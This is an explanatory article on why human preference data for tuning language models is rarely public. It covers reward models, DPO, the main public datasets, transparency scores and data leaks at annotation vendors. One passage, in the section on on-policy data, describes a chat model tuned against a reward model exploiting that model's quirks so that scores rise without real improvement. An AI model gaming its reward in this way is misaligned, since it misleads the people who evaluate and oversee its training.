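# Why human feedback training data is rarely public, and how outside researchers study tuned models without it

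## What is human feedback data, and how does it differ from pretraining data?

Human feedback data consists of people's recorded judgements of answers from a language model, the kind of program that runs chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the most common form, preference data, each record contains a request to the model (the prompt), two or more answers, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. Ratings on a scale and thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks are also feedback data. Developers use these records to train a model that can already write fluently to give answers that are more helpful and less likely to cause harm.

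Developers seldom publish human feedback data, so outsiders who want to know why a model flatters users, or why it refuses one request and accepts a similar one, usually have only the finished model to examine. How much they are missing depends on when the data is used in training and what the model learns from it.

### The training sequence

Training a chat model begins with pretraining. A developer gathers a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct tokens more probable. The Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its OLMo 2 family of models along with the models themselves, which gives an unusually full view of this stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues,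 2025) lists about 3.9 trillion tokens in 3.08 billion documents. Over 95% of the tokens come from web pages, and the rest come from code, academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both models name George W. Bush. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, while Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through further training, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

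Post-training is all the training that happens after pretraining. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order, which starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark which answer in each pair they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Finally, the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to produce answers that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

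Real pipelines depart from this order. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did not fine-tune on example answers in the early pipeline described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It instead trained the starting model to behave as if a long prompt describing a good assistant came before every conversation. Many newer pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model only when an automatic check succeeds, for instance when the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RLVR needs prompts with checkable answers but no human judgments, so its datasets are not feedback data. Lambert now treats RLHF as one component of post-training beside SFT and RLVR, used mainly for the style of answers and subtle preferences that are hard to put into a rule.

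### A single preference record

Bai and colleagues hired workers through two online labour platforms to hold open-ended conversations with models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible answers and picked one, and the conversation continued from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The worker also rated the strength of each preference on a row of buttons running from one answer to the other. In the textbook's chapter on preference data, Lambert describes the row as an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so workers could not record a tie.

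In the record below, the question, both answers and the verdict on each come from an example in the workers' instructions. The position on the scale is an illustration.

| Field | Content | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation so far: a cat owner has just got a dog and asks how to introduce the two | The reward model reads it before each answer |
| Answer A | Introduce them slowly, give each its own safe space, and see a vet or trainer if serious problems arise | Becomes the "chosen" answer |
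| Answer B | An invented statistic about multi-pet households, then advice to feed the animals side by side at every meal | Becomes the "rejected" answer |
| Choice | A | Decides which answer goes in which place |
| Strength | Position 2 of 8, a clear preference for A | Filters out the weakest preferences, then drops away |
| Task | Helpfulness | Fixes what the choice means |
| Source of the answers | The project's earliest model | Sorts the record into a dataset |

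Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest preference, which removed positions 4 and 5 on an eight-point scale. They then treated all the remaining comparisons as binary and gave them equal weight, so six degrees of preference became two and the data no longer showed how strongly a worker preferred one answer. Almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" in this way, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook.

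The record does not include the reason for the choice. Answer A may have won because it was accurate, modest, or kinder in tone, and researchers can separate these explanations only by using many other comparisons. The "chosen" label shows only which answer the worker liked better, and both answers can be wrong. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they noticed that workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

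The task field is needed to interpret a worker's choice. In a separate set of conversations, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and pick the *more harmful* of the two answers. A choice therefore had opposite meanings in the two datasets, and anyone who had the choices without the instructions could read the harmfulness comparisons, a little over a quarter of the total, backwards.

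### From choices to scores

A reward model has to turn a pile of either-or choices into a score for each answer. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

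Suppose answer A has a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 points gives 95%.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73%. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A reward of 2.0 on one prompt therefore cannot be compared with a reward of 2.0 on another.

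Nobody knows the scores at the start, so the reward model estimates one for each answer. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the worker's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the worker chose A and 1.31 if the worker chose B. Reducing the total penalty over many thousands of pairs makes the scores fit the choices more closely. Bai and colleagues checked the result on comparisons held out from training. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data gave well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that workers preferred the higher-scoring answer about as often as the formula predicted. The probabilities from a reward model trained on both kinds of task were slightly under-confident.

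Good calibration shows that a reward model predicts the choices of the people who labelled its data, but it doesn't show whether the model predicts anyone else's. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time, although Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor. When they looked for their most prolific workers, they also found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Lambert objects more broadly that the formula assumes a single stable score behind every choice, whereas human preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed and can be circular. A reward model is better understood as a summary of what certain people chose under certain instructions at a certain time.

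### The RLHF objective and its shortcut

With a reward model in hand, the simplest plan would be to push the chat model towards the highest scores it can reach. That plan fails, because the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers and may give high scores to strange text outside it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that they started with. The quantity to maximise is

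average reward of the model's answers − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A language model assigns every possible answer a probability, and the logarithm of that probability is the answer's log-probability. If tuning makes an answer about 150 times more probable, its log-probability rises by about 5. With β set to 0.1, that answer loses 0.5 points of reward, so the increase is worthwhile only if the answer scores well enough to make up for the loss. The KL term is the average rise in log-probability over the answers that the tuned model writes.

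A large β keeps the tuned model close to its starting point, and a small β gives the reward model more influence. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still defines the problem by this objective and assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

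Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Their argument starts from a known solution. For any reward and any β, the best possible tuned model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward / β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues ran this relation in reverse. If the tuned model is the best response to some reward, then comparing it with the starting model reveals that reward, up to a rescaling term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers, so the unknown term cancels:

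r(A) − r(B) = β × (rise in log-probability of A − rise in log-probability of B)

The developer can put this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the chat model itself on the recorded choices. Suppose β is 0.1 and tuning has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 6 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 4. The difference is 10, so the implied reward gap is 1.0, and the model in effect predicts the worker's choice with a probability of 73%. Further training widens the gap and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, but it uses the same records of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. It also means that a tuned model and its starting point together imply a reward, which outsiders can look for when the data is missing.

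### Why the answers should come from the model in training

Preference data is most useful when its answers resemble those the model would write itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls a pair on-policy if its answers came from the model being trained or from a recent checkpoint (a saved version of that model). Lambert uses the term a little more loosely, for answers from the current family of models.

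A comparison gives information about the two answers in it and others like them. Suppose an early model invents web links and workers mark it down for that. Once the model stops doing so, those comparisons are of little further use in training it, and they don't cover whatever faults the newer version has acquired. A reward model trained on comparisons can likewise misjudge answers unlike those in its training data. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about American presidential elections with two answers written by people. One admitted ignorance, and the other was polished but contained subtle errors. The reward model scored the answer with errors much higher. They thought this was probably because it had been trained only on text from models, which included nothing like this.

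Reinforcement learning makes the blind spot more dangerous because it pushes the model toward high scores wherever they occur. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then tuned a chat model against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both reward models gave the answers rising scores. After that, the one used for tuning gave higher scores than the other, which showed that part of the apparent progress came from its quirks.

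Human feedback data can go stale even in reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws the usual contrast between the common reinforcement learning algorithms, which generate new answers at every step, and DPO, which uses a fixed dataset that goes stale as the model changes. In RLHF, however, the new answers are scored by a reward model trained on comparisons that people made earlier, using an earlier model's answers. To address this, Bai and colleagues had workers compare answers from updated models on a roughly weekly cycle for about five weeks, collected 22,000 new comparisons and retrained.

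To see whether the new comparisons helped, Bai and colleagues trained two chat models with the same settings on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the earliest model. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of answers that a reward model had picked as better, and 15,000 from the updated models. Workers clearly preferred the second chat model. The amount of data can't explain this preference, but the newer comparisons may not be the only cause, because the mixed dataset also contained better answers. The workers had also probably improved during the project, according to Bai and colleagues. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a closer test that used the same prompts throughout. DPO gave better average results with pairs that included an answer from the model about to be tuned than with pairs written entirely by other models.

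Other results show that on-policy data helps but isn't strictly required. Almost all the comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, yet chat models more than fifty times smaller still improved when trained on those comparisons. The main finding about DPO data in *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the successor to OLMo 2, is that the two answers in a pair should contrast strongly. New pairs chosen for this contrast significantly outperformed the OLMo 2 preference data, some of which was on-policy.

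The mismatch between the model being trained and the model that wrote the answers is an immediate practical problem for researchers who use someone else's data. DPO needs a starting model, ideally the one that wrote the answers. When that model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the preferred answers and used it as the starting model. They did this to reduce the mismatch and did not claim that it removed it.

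Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples don't have this problem. Lambert explains that SFT starts from a base model and trains it to imitate examples, without comparing a better answer with a worse one, so it matters much less who wrote each example.

### Pretraining data and feedback data side by side

OLMo 2 used far more data for pretraining than for tuning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) puts its uncompressed pretraining text at 22.4 terabytes, with another 5.14 terabytes for a short second phase on higher-quality text. The tuning data consists of 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 preference pairs for DPO and 29,900 items for reinforcement learning. There are about 8,000 pretraining documents for every preference pair. Recording which answer was preferred takes one bit per pair, so the choices alone would fit into 47 kilobytes,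 although the prompts and answers take up far more.

The 378,000 preference pairs are AI feedback, and no person made the choices. Walsh and colleagues collected answers from a pool of 20 models, including development versions of OLMo 2, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random pick from the others became the rejected one. The pairs therefore show how much preference data a modern open model uses, but not what people prefer. The 29,900 reinforcement learning items are prompts with checkable answers. The Anthropic project is a better guide to a large collection of human choices, since it gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 on harmful behaviour.

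| | Pretraining text | Feedback data |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Web pages, papers and code that people wrote for other purposes | Judgements on model answers, which a developer commissions or collects from users |
| Size | 22.4 terabytes for OLMo 2 | 378,000 pairs for OLMo 2; about 162,000 human comparisons for Bai and colleagues |
| Cost | Little for each document; most of the money goes on filtering and computing | About $500,000 for a smaller contract of some six weeks, according to Lambert |
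| Who holds a copy | Website owners, web archives and anyone who collected the same pages | The developer, and perhaps the firm that supplied the workers |
| What training takes from each item | A prediction to correct at every token | One choice between two whole answers |
| How soon it goes stale | Slowly: the OLMo 2 mix had already served another model, OLMoE | As soon as the model's answers change much; Bai and colleagues updated theirs about weekly |

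The preference data changes a model visibly, even though the dataset is small. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to another model's, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 11.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 38.3 after DPO. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, going from 68.0 to 67.9, while its safety score fell from 94.3 to 90.3. Walsh and colleagues could attribute these shifts to DPO because they had kept the model from before that stage. An outsider who has only the final version of a commercial model sees the combined effect of every training stage.

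### A dataset with no public original

Companies keep their pretraining mixtures private, as they do their feedback data, and Walsh and colleagues point out that even a model with downloadable parameters is only the end product of a long recipe. The difference is that most pretraining text is also available publicly, so an outsider can roughly approximate a company's mixture by collecting web pages, code and papers from the same places. The Allen Institute did this largely by combining collections that others had already published, and the resulting models were competitive with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on English academic tests. Similar scores do not prove that the mixtures were similar, and a company may hold licensed or private text that no web crawl would find. The approximation is still useful, and researchers can improve it gradually.

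Outside researchers have no such starting point for commissioned judgements. A company creates each record by paying someone to choose between answers from its own model, often an internal version that it never released. That person follows instructions that, as Lambert notes, people outside the laboratory normally never see. When the judgements come from users of a chat product, the prompts are also private conversations. A researcher can hire people to compare a public model's answers, but this produces a new dataset with different answers, different judges and probably different instructions. Without the original, the researcher cannot measure how much the two datasets differ.

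AI feedback is somewhat easier to reproduce. Because Walsh and colleagues published their prompts, their pool of models and the exact version of the GPT-4o judge, another team could repeat the labelling as long as OpenAI keeps that version running. The same would be true of a commercial model if its developer disclosed as much. Lambert writes that outsiders currently do not even know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

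## Which feedback datasets are public, and how close are they to what companies use?

Researchers can download several large collections of feedback data, including a few that AI companies built for their own experiments. None is known to be the main feedback data behind a leading chat model in use today. A public dataset is a good substitute for a private one only if similar people judged similar answers under similar instructions. Companies have disclosed less and less about all three since 2023.

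### The main public datasets

OpenAI released two of the earliest public feedback datasets. For its summarization dataset (2020), paid contractors compared short summaries of Reddit posts. For its WebGPT dataset (2021), they compared long answers from a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their tuning methods, reports about 179,000 comparisons of summaries and 16,900 of WebGPT answers. Both projects came before OpenAI's chat models and are only loosely connected to them.

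Anthropic followed in 2022 with HH-RLHF, which contains about 160,000 of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. Chalkidis surveyed six model families and found published preference data only for Claude, and that data comes from research that preceded the first Claude.

Groups without a commercial chat model to protect have also gathered human judgements. Volunteers for OpenAssistant (2023), a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, then rated and ranked each other's work. Academic researchers created PRISM (2024) by asking people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models and score the answers. They linked each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so others can study how preferences differ between groups. The chip company NVIDIA paid annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) and HelpSteer3-Preference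 (2025), which Lambert names in 2026 as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

UltraFeedback (2023) is widely used, but its ratings come from an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which rated four answers to each prompt. Developers usually turn the ratings into pairs in the same way as for OLMo 2.

| Dataset | Approximate size | Who judged | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 179,000 comparisons | Paid contractors | Mostly OpenAI's models |
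| WebGPT, 2021 | 16,900 comparisons | Paid contractors | A web-searching GPT-3 |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | 160,000 comparisons | US crowdworkers | Anthropic's early models |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 161,000 messages with 461,000 ratings | Over 13,500 volunteers | Mostly the volunteers |
| UltraFeedback, 2023 | 64,000 prompts with four answers each | GPT-4 | A pool of 17 models |
| PRISM, 2024 | 8,000 conversations | 1,500 participants | 21 models |
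| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | Under 10,000 comparisons | Paid annotators | A mix of models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,000 comparisons | Paid annotators | A mix of models |

Most of the licences are permissive. Anthropic released HH-RLHF under the MIT licence, OpenAssistant uses Apache 2.0, and NVIDIA's two datasets require only attribution, so a company may train a commercial product on any of them. PRISM requires only attribution for the text that people wrote, but restricts the models' answers to non-commercial use.

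Some researchers avoid hiring judges by turning forum votes into comparisons. Stanford's SHP dataset does this with Reddit, and another collection has millions of comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The votes reflect human preferences, but people rather than models wrote the answers, and voters can favor a joke or an early reply as easily as a helpful answer.

The Allen Institute has published the complete preference data for its open models. GPT-4o judged the answers for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. For many of the pairs in Olmo 3, the institute used no judge and treated a large model's answer as better than a much smaller model's. Researchers can trace in detail how these models learned from the preference data, but people made few of the choices in it.

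### Unequal access to Arena votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Visitors ask their own questions and the models are recent, so the votes resemble a company's private data more closely than ratings from a 2022 crowdworker project do. The site's operators have published samples of this data, starting with 33,000 conversations in 2023.

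Companies with models on the site can obtain much more than these samples. When a visitor prompts a commercial model, the site sends the prompt to the company's servers, where the company can keep it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4.

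Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by fine-tuning a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from 500 Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena's operators disputed the paper, arguing that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, so it was not unfair for some to submit more. They also pointed out that a model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment did not show that the same gain would appear in votes from people. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

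Most of this dispute is about whether the rankings are fair. The reply changes little for outsiders who need feedback data, because a company with many models on the site still sees far more prompts than a university waiting for the next public sample.

### Data that companies described and kept

Meta's paper on Llama 2 (2023) describes a large private collection. According to Chalkidis, it holds about 1.4 million human comparisons, nearly nine times as many as HH-RLHF, and Meta released none of them. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. They compared answers separately for helpfulness and safety, and for safety they also recorded whether each answer was safe. Bai and colleagues had discarded the strength of each preference, but Meta used it in training, so that the reward model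 learned to score two answers further apart when the annotator saw a big difference.

Meta also collected the comparisons in stages (14, by Lambert's count) as the model changed, so the answers being compared came from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Anyone can download Llama 2's parameters, but without the comparisons nobody outside Meta can repeat the training that turned the base model into the chat model.

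OpenAI's work on InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, was probably on a similar scale. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt. Chalkidis reports about 51,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, which would give between about 300,000 and 1.8 million pairs before OpenAI dropped ties. OpenAI published the final version of its instructions to labellers, but not the rankings.

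These figures are for older models. Chalkidis found no count of human comparisons in the documents for GPT-4 or any later GPT model, for any Claude model after the first, or for any Gemini or Gemma model. For Llama 3, Meta said only that it had improved the quantity and quality of its data.

### Why public datasets are imperfect substitutes

The age of the answers is the most obvious problem. The comparisons in HH-RLHF don't cover writing long programs or using tools, which people now ask chat models to do. Newer collections such as HelpSteer3-Preference have better answers, but those answers come from a mixture of models, so few are from the model that any one developer is training.

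The people who gave the feedback also differed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and selected people who tended to agree with its researchers. Of these contractors, 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic's crowdworkers all lived in the United States, 68% were white, and the company did not screen them for agreement with its researchers. The two groups might well disagree about whether an answer was rude, too cautious or politically slanted. Nobody can check this, because only Anthropic's comparisons are public and the two groups judged different answers.

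Different instructions can reverse a label even when the labeller and the answers stay the same. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. If a user asked for something risky, the same labeller could correctly prefer an answer that complied during the first task and a refusal during the second. Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Alibaba's criteria for Qwen 2.5 include conciseness, which should favour shorter answers in close cases. A researcher who trains a model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and finds that it writes long answers therefore learns little about why Qwen's answers are long or short.

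The datasets also differ in where their prompts come from. Workers for Anthropic and Meta made up their own, whereas OpenAI drew on requests that customers had typed into its service. People paid to start a conversation probably ask for different things than people who need a task done. Chalkidis found that developers poorly document how they select prompts, although this selection determines which situations the feedback covers.

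While Meta waited for its first annotations, it trained Llama 2's reward models on public data: HH-RLHF, OpenAI's two datasets, SHP and Stack Exchange votes. This data was evidently good enough to start with, but Meta went on to pay for 1.4 million comparisons of its own, which suggests that it didn't consider the public data sufficient. Researchers can use public datasets to study how preference training works in general, but they can't assume that a private dataset would have the same effects. Chalkidis says it is unclear how similar public datasets are to the ones companies use.

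### No open model with a complete human record

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Researchers would need the model, the comparisons and the collection methods to trace a behaviour back to the judgements that caused it. Each of the best-known projects left out at least one of these. Anthropic published comparisons and described its methods but did not release the model. Meta published the Llama 2 model but not the comparisons. OpenAI published the labelling instructions for InstructGPT but not the model or the rankings.

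OpenAssistant is a partial exception to Lambert's finding, since the project released its data, a description of how volunteers produced it, and models trained on it. But those models are now far behind current ones, and the volunteers mostly ranked answers written by other volunteers. The finding holds best for models that people still use.

Lambert's account of the market for human data explains why open projects rarely collect it. A team has to find a supplier, agree on detailed instructions, and have its training system ready before the first weekly batch arrives. Suppliers favour large customers, and a first-time buyer may find that the data doesn't improve its model. Many new teams therefore use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. As a result, most models with fully public preference data learned from another model's judgements. The preference data for the models that probably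 learned most from people is private.

Even that contrast is uncertain, because nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their preference data still comes from people. Meta has said that most of the data used to tune Llama 3 was model-generated, but that data includes example answers as well as preferences. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 state that workers on several data platforms select preferred outputs, and those for Claude 4 contain a similar statement. Neither company said what share of its preference data came from people. A large public collection of human comparisons might resemble only a minor part of the data a company uses.

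### What companies disclose about their data

If companies fully described their feedback data, researchers could at least judge how much a public dataset differed from it. Chalkidis searched the published documents on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen for answers to ten questions. The questions covered the goals of tuning, the hiring and training of annotators, the choice of prompts, and the amount, filtering, use and publication of the data. He graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account).

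Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever provided high-quality information, all of it about early projects in 2022 and 2023. Later documents concentrated on test results and new abilities. Google says little about how it collected human preferences for Gemma beyond the fact that raters compared pairs of answers. Chalkidis thinks secrecy is part of the explanation, but also suggests that companies may have had little new to report about human feedback and were relying more on AI feedback.

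His grades are one person's reading of public documents, and he left out several important developers, including DeepSeek and the Allen Institute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a larger project with similar results, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored each company on every indicator. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

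The size of that fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made several stricter, and added companies they had never scored before. Comparing only the nine companies scored in both years is more informative, though the new indicators still affect the result. Seven of the nine declined. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to the project's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), also records a decline in transparency in 2025 after an improvement in 2024.

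Five of the indicators bear most directly on feedback data. They ask a company to name

- its five largest sources of new human-generated data
- the instructions it gave for producing that data
- the pay, location and protections of the people who did the work
- any third party with direct access to the training data
- enough detail for an outsider to replicate the data.

The 12 indicators on data acquisition include those on sources, instructions and workers, and the five on data properties include those on access and replication.

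| Company | Total out of 100 | Data acquisition, out of 12 | Data properties, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
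| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Only IBM, and possibly Writer, can have scored points for giving outsiders access to their data. Eight companies received no points for data properties, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each received one, for disclosing the size of their data. All three let people download their models, so open weights are a poor guide to whether outsiders can see the data.

Some of the low scores are partly due to companies not cooperating. Wan and colleagues compiled the reports for Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, and might have missed information that the companies would have pointed out or newly disclosed. OpenAI, however, submitted its own report. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists scores of zero for the treatment of data workers and for the instructions for human-generated data, where the answer is "Not disclosed", although OpenAI had published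 its labelling instructions in full in 2022. Meta has also become less open about its instructions, earning the point for them in an earlier edition of the Index but losing it in 2025.

IBM received every available point for data, so a company can meet these standards and still sell its models. But the Index mainly gives points for describing data. Its indicators on human-generated data cover example answers and other commissioned text as well as preferences, and a company can earn points by describing its sources, instructions and working conditions without publishing any preference comparisons.

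## Why do developers keep feedback data private?

Companies rarely explain why they withhold feedback data, so most of the known reasons come from people who have bought, worked on or investigated the data. The reasons differ in how much they prevent a developer from publishing. A developer that can't publish a whole dataset might still publish its instructions to annotators, basic statistics (such as how many comparisons it used and how many came from people), or a small sample without personal details.

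### Competition and cost

Human judgements are expensive. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At the human prices, a contract of about $500,000, which he gives as a small example, would buy roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Replacing Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million with human annotators, and under $14,000 with AI feedback.

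Feedback data can be expensive, and a competitor that could download it would avoid that expense. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, Lambert reported in the Interconnects newsletter post *Closed-API vs Open-source continues* that companies were paying the vendor Surge AI between $100,000 and $1 million for a dataset covering one task. He thought few of them would share what they had bought.

A competitor who copied the finished dataset would also save time by skipping the failed attempts. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical contract as six weekly batches. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the task, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. If all goes well, the data is visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never reached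 a final model.

Lambert says leading laboratories treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", even though academic studies find that AI feedback works about as well. He says human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but have biases that can carry over into the tuned model. This is one practitioner's view, and he cites no internal company results to support it. Companies themselves have said little, although xAI has argued in court that a law requiring it to describe its training data would expose trade secrets.

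The competitive reason for keeping feedback data private weakens as the data ages, because a dataset built around a retired model's answers would help a competitor much less than one built around a current model's. A company could therefore publish old comparisons after a delay and lose little advantage. Meta has not done so for Llama 2, which is now several generations old. A company could also publish statistics about its data, as Meta did when it gave the number of comparisons.

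The competitive value of labelling instructions is harder to judge. They apply to any model, so they stay valuable after the answers are outdated, and a competitor could use them to commission new data. But OpenAI published its full labelling instructions for InstructGPT in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and still became the market leader.

### Leaks at Scale AI and Mercor

Two security failures offer a rare view of how the industry handles this material. In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, a vendor that recruits and manages annotators, had kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters examined thousands of pages in 85 documents, which included training data and at least seven confidential instruction manuals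 for Google projects.

Someone considered the files secret enough to mark them "confidential", but Scale AI protected them badly. Protecting such files is difficult partly because annotators need the instructions to do their work, so a vendor must share them with a large and changing group of people. A determined competitor could probably have found the files more easily than a university researcher could have obtained them by asking.

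The second failure involved Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. The attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

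Wired then reported that Meta had indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor. A Meta spokesman confirmed the pause, according to a press report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

It is less clear what the attackers obtained. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* describes samples that the hacking group Lapsus$ posted, including Slack material and two videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. The Next Web (2026) said the breach might have exposed how several companies select data and instruct annotators, and argued that these methods would be harder for competitors to copy than a dataset. Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the breach.

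Meta's response fits the idea that feedback methods are valuable secrets but doesn't prove it, because a company might suspend any hacked supplier to protect its own systems or its workers' personal details. OpenAI faced a similar risk and made a different choice. Mercor was paying the reviewers on OpenAI's conversation-review project when details of the project emerged that September, according to Clubic, a French technology site. The companies evidently want secrecy, but they share vendors with competitors and accept some risk of exposure.

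### Vendor contracts

A company that buys preference data may not have the right to publish it. Lambert writes that vendors' default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data, and that the prohibition can be in the fine print. He doesn't quote a contract or estimate how many include such a term. Vendors probably include it because they can't sell similar data to the next customer if the first one gives it away.

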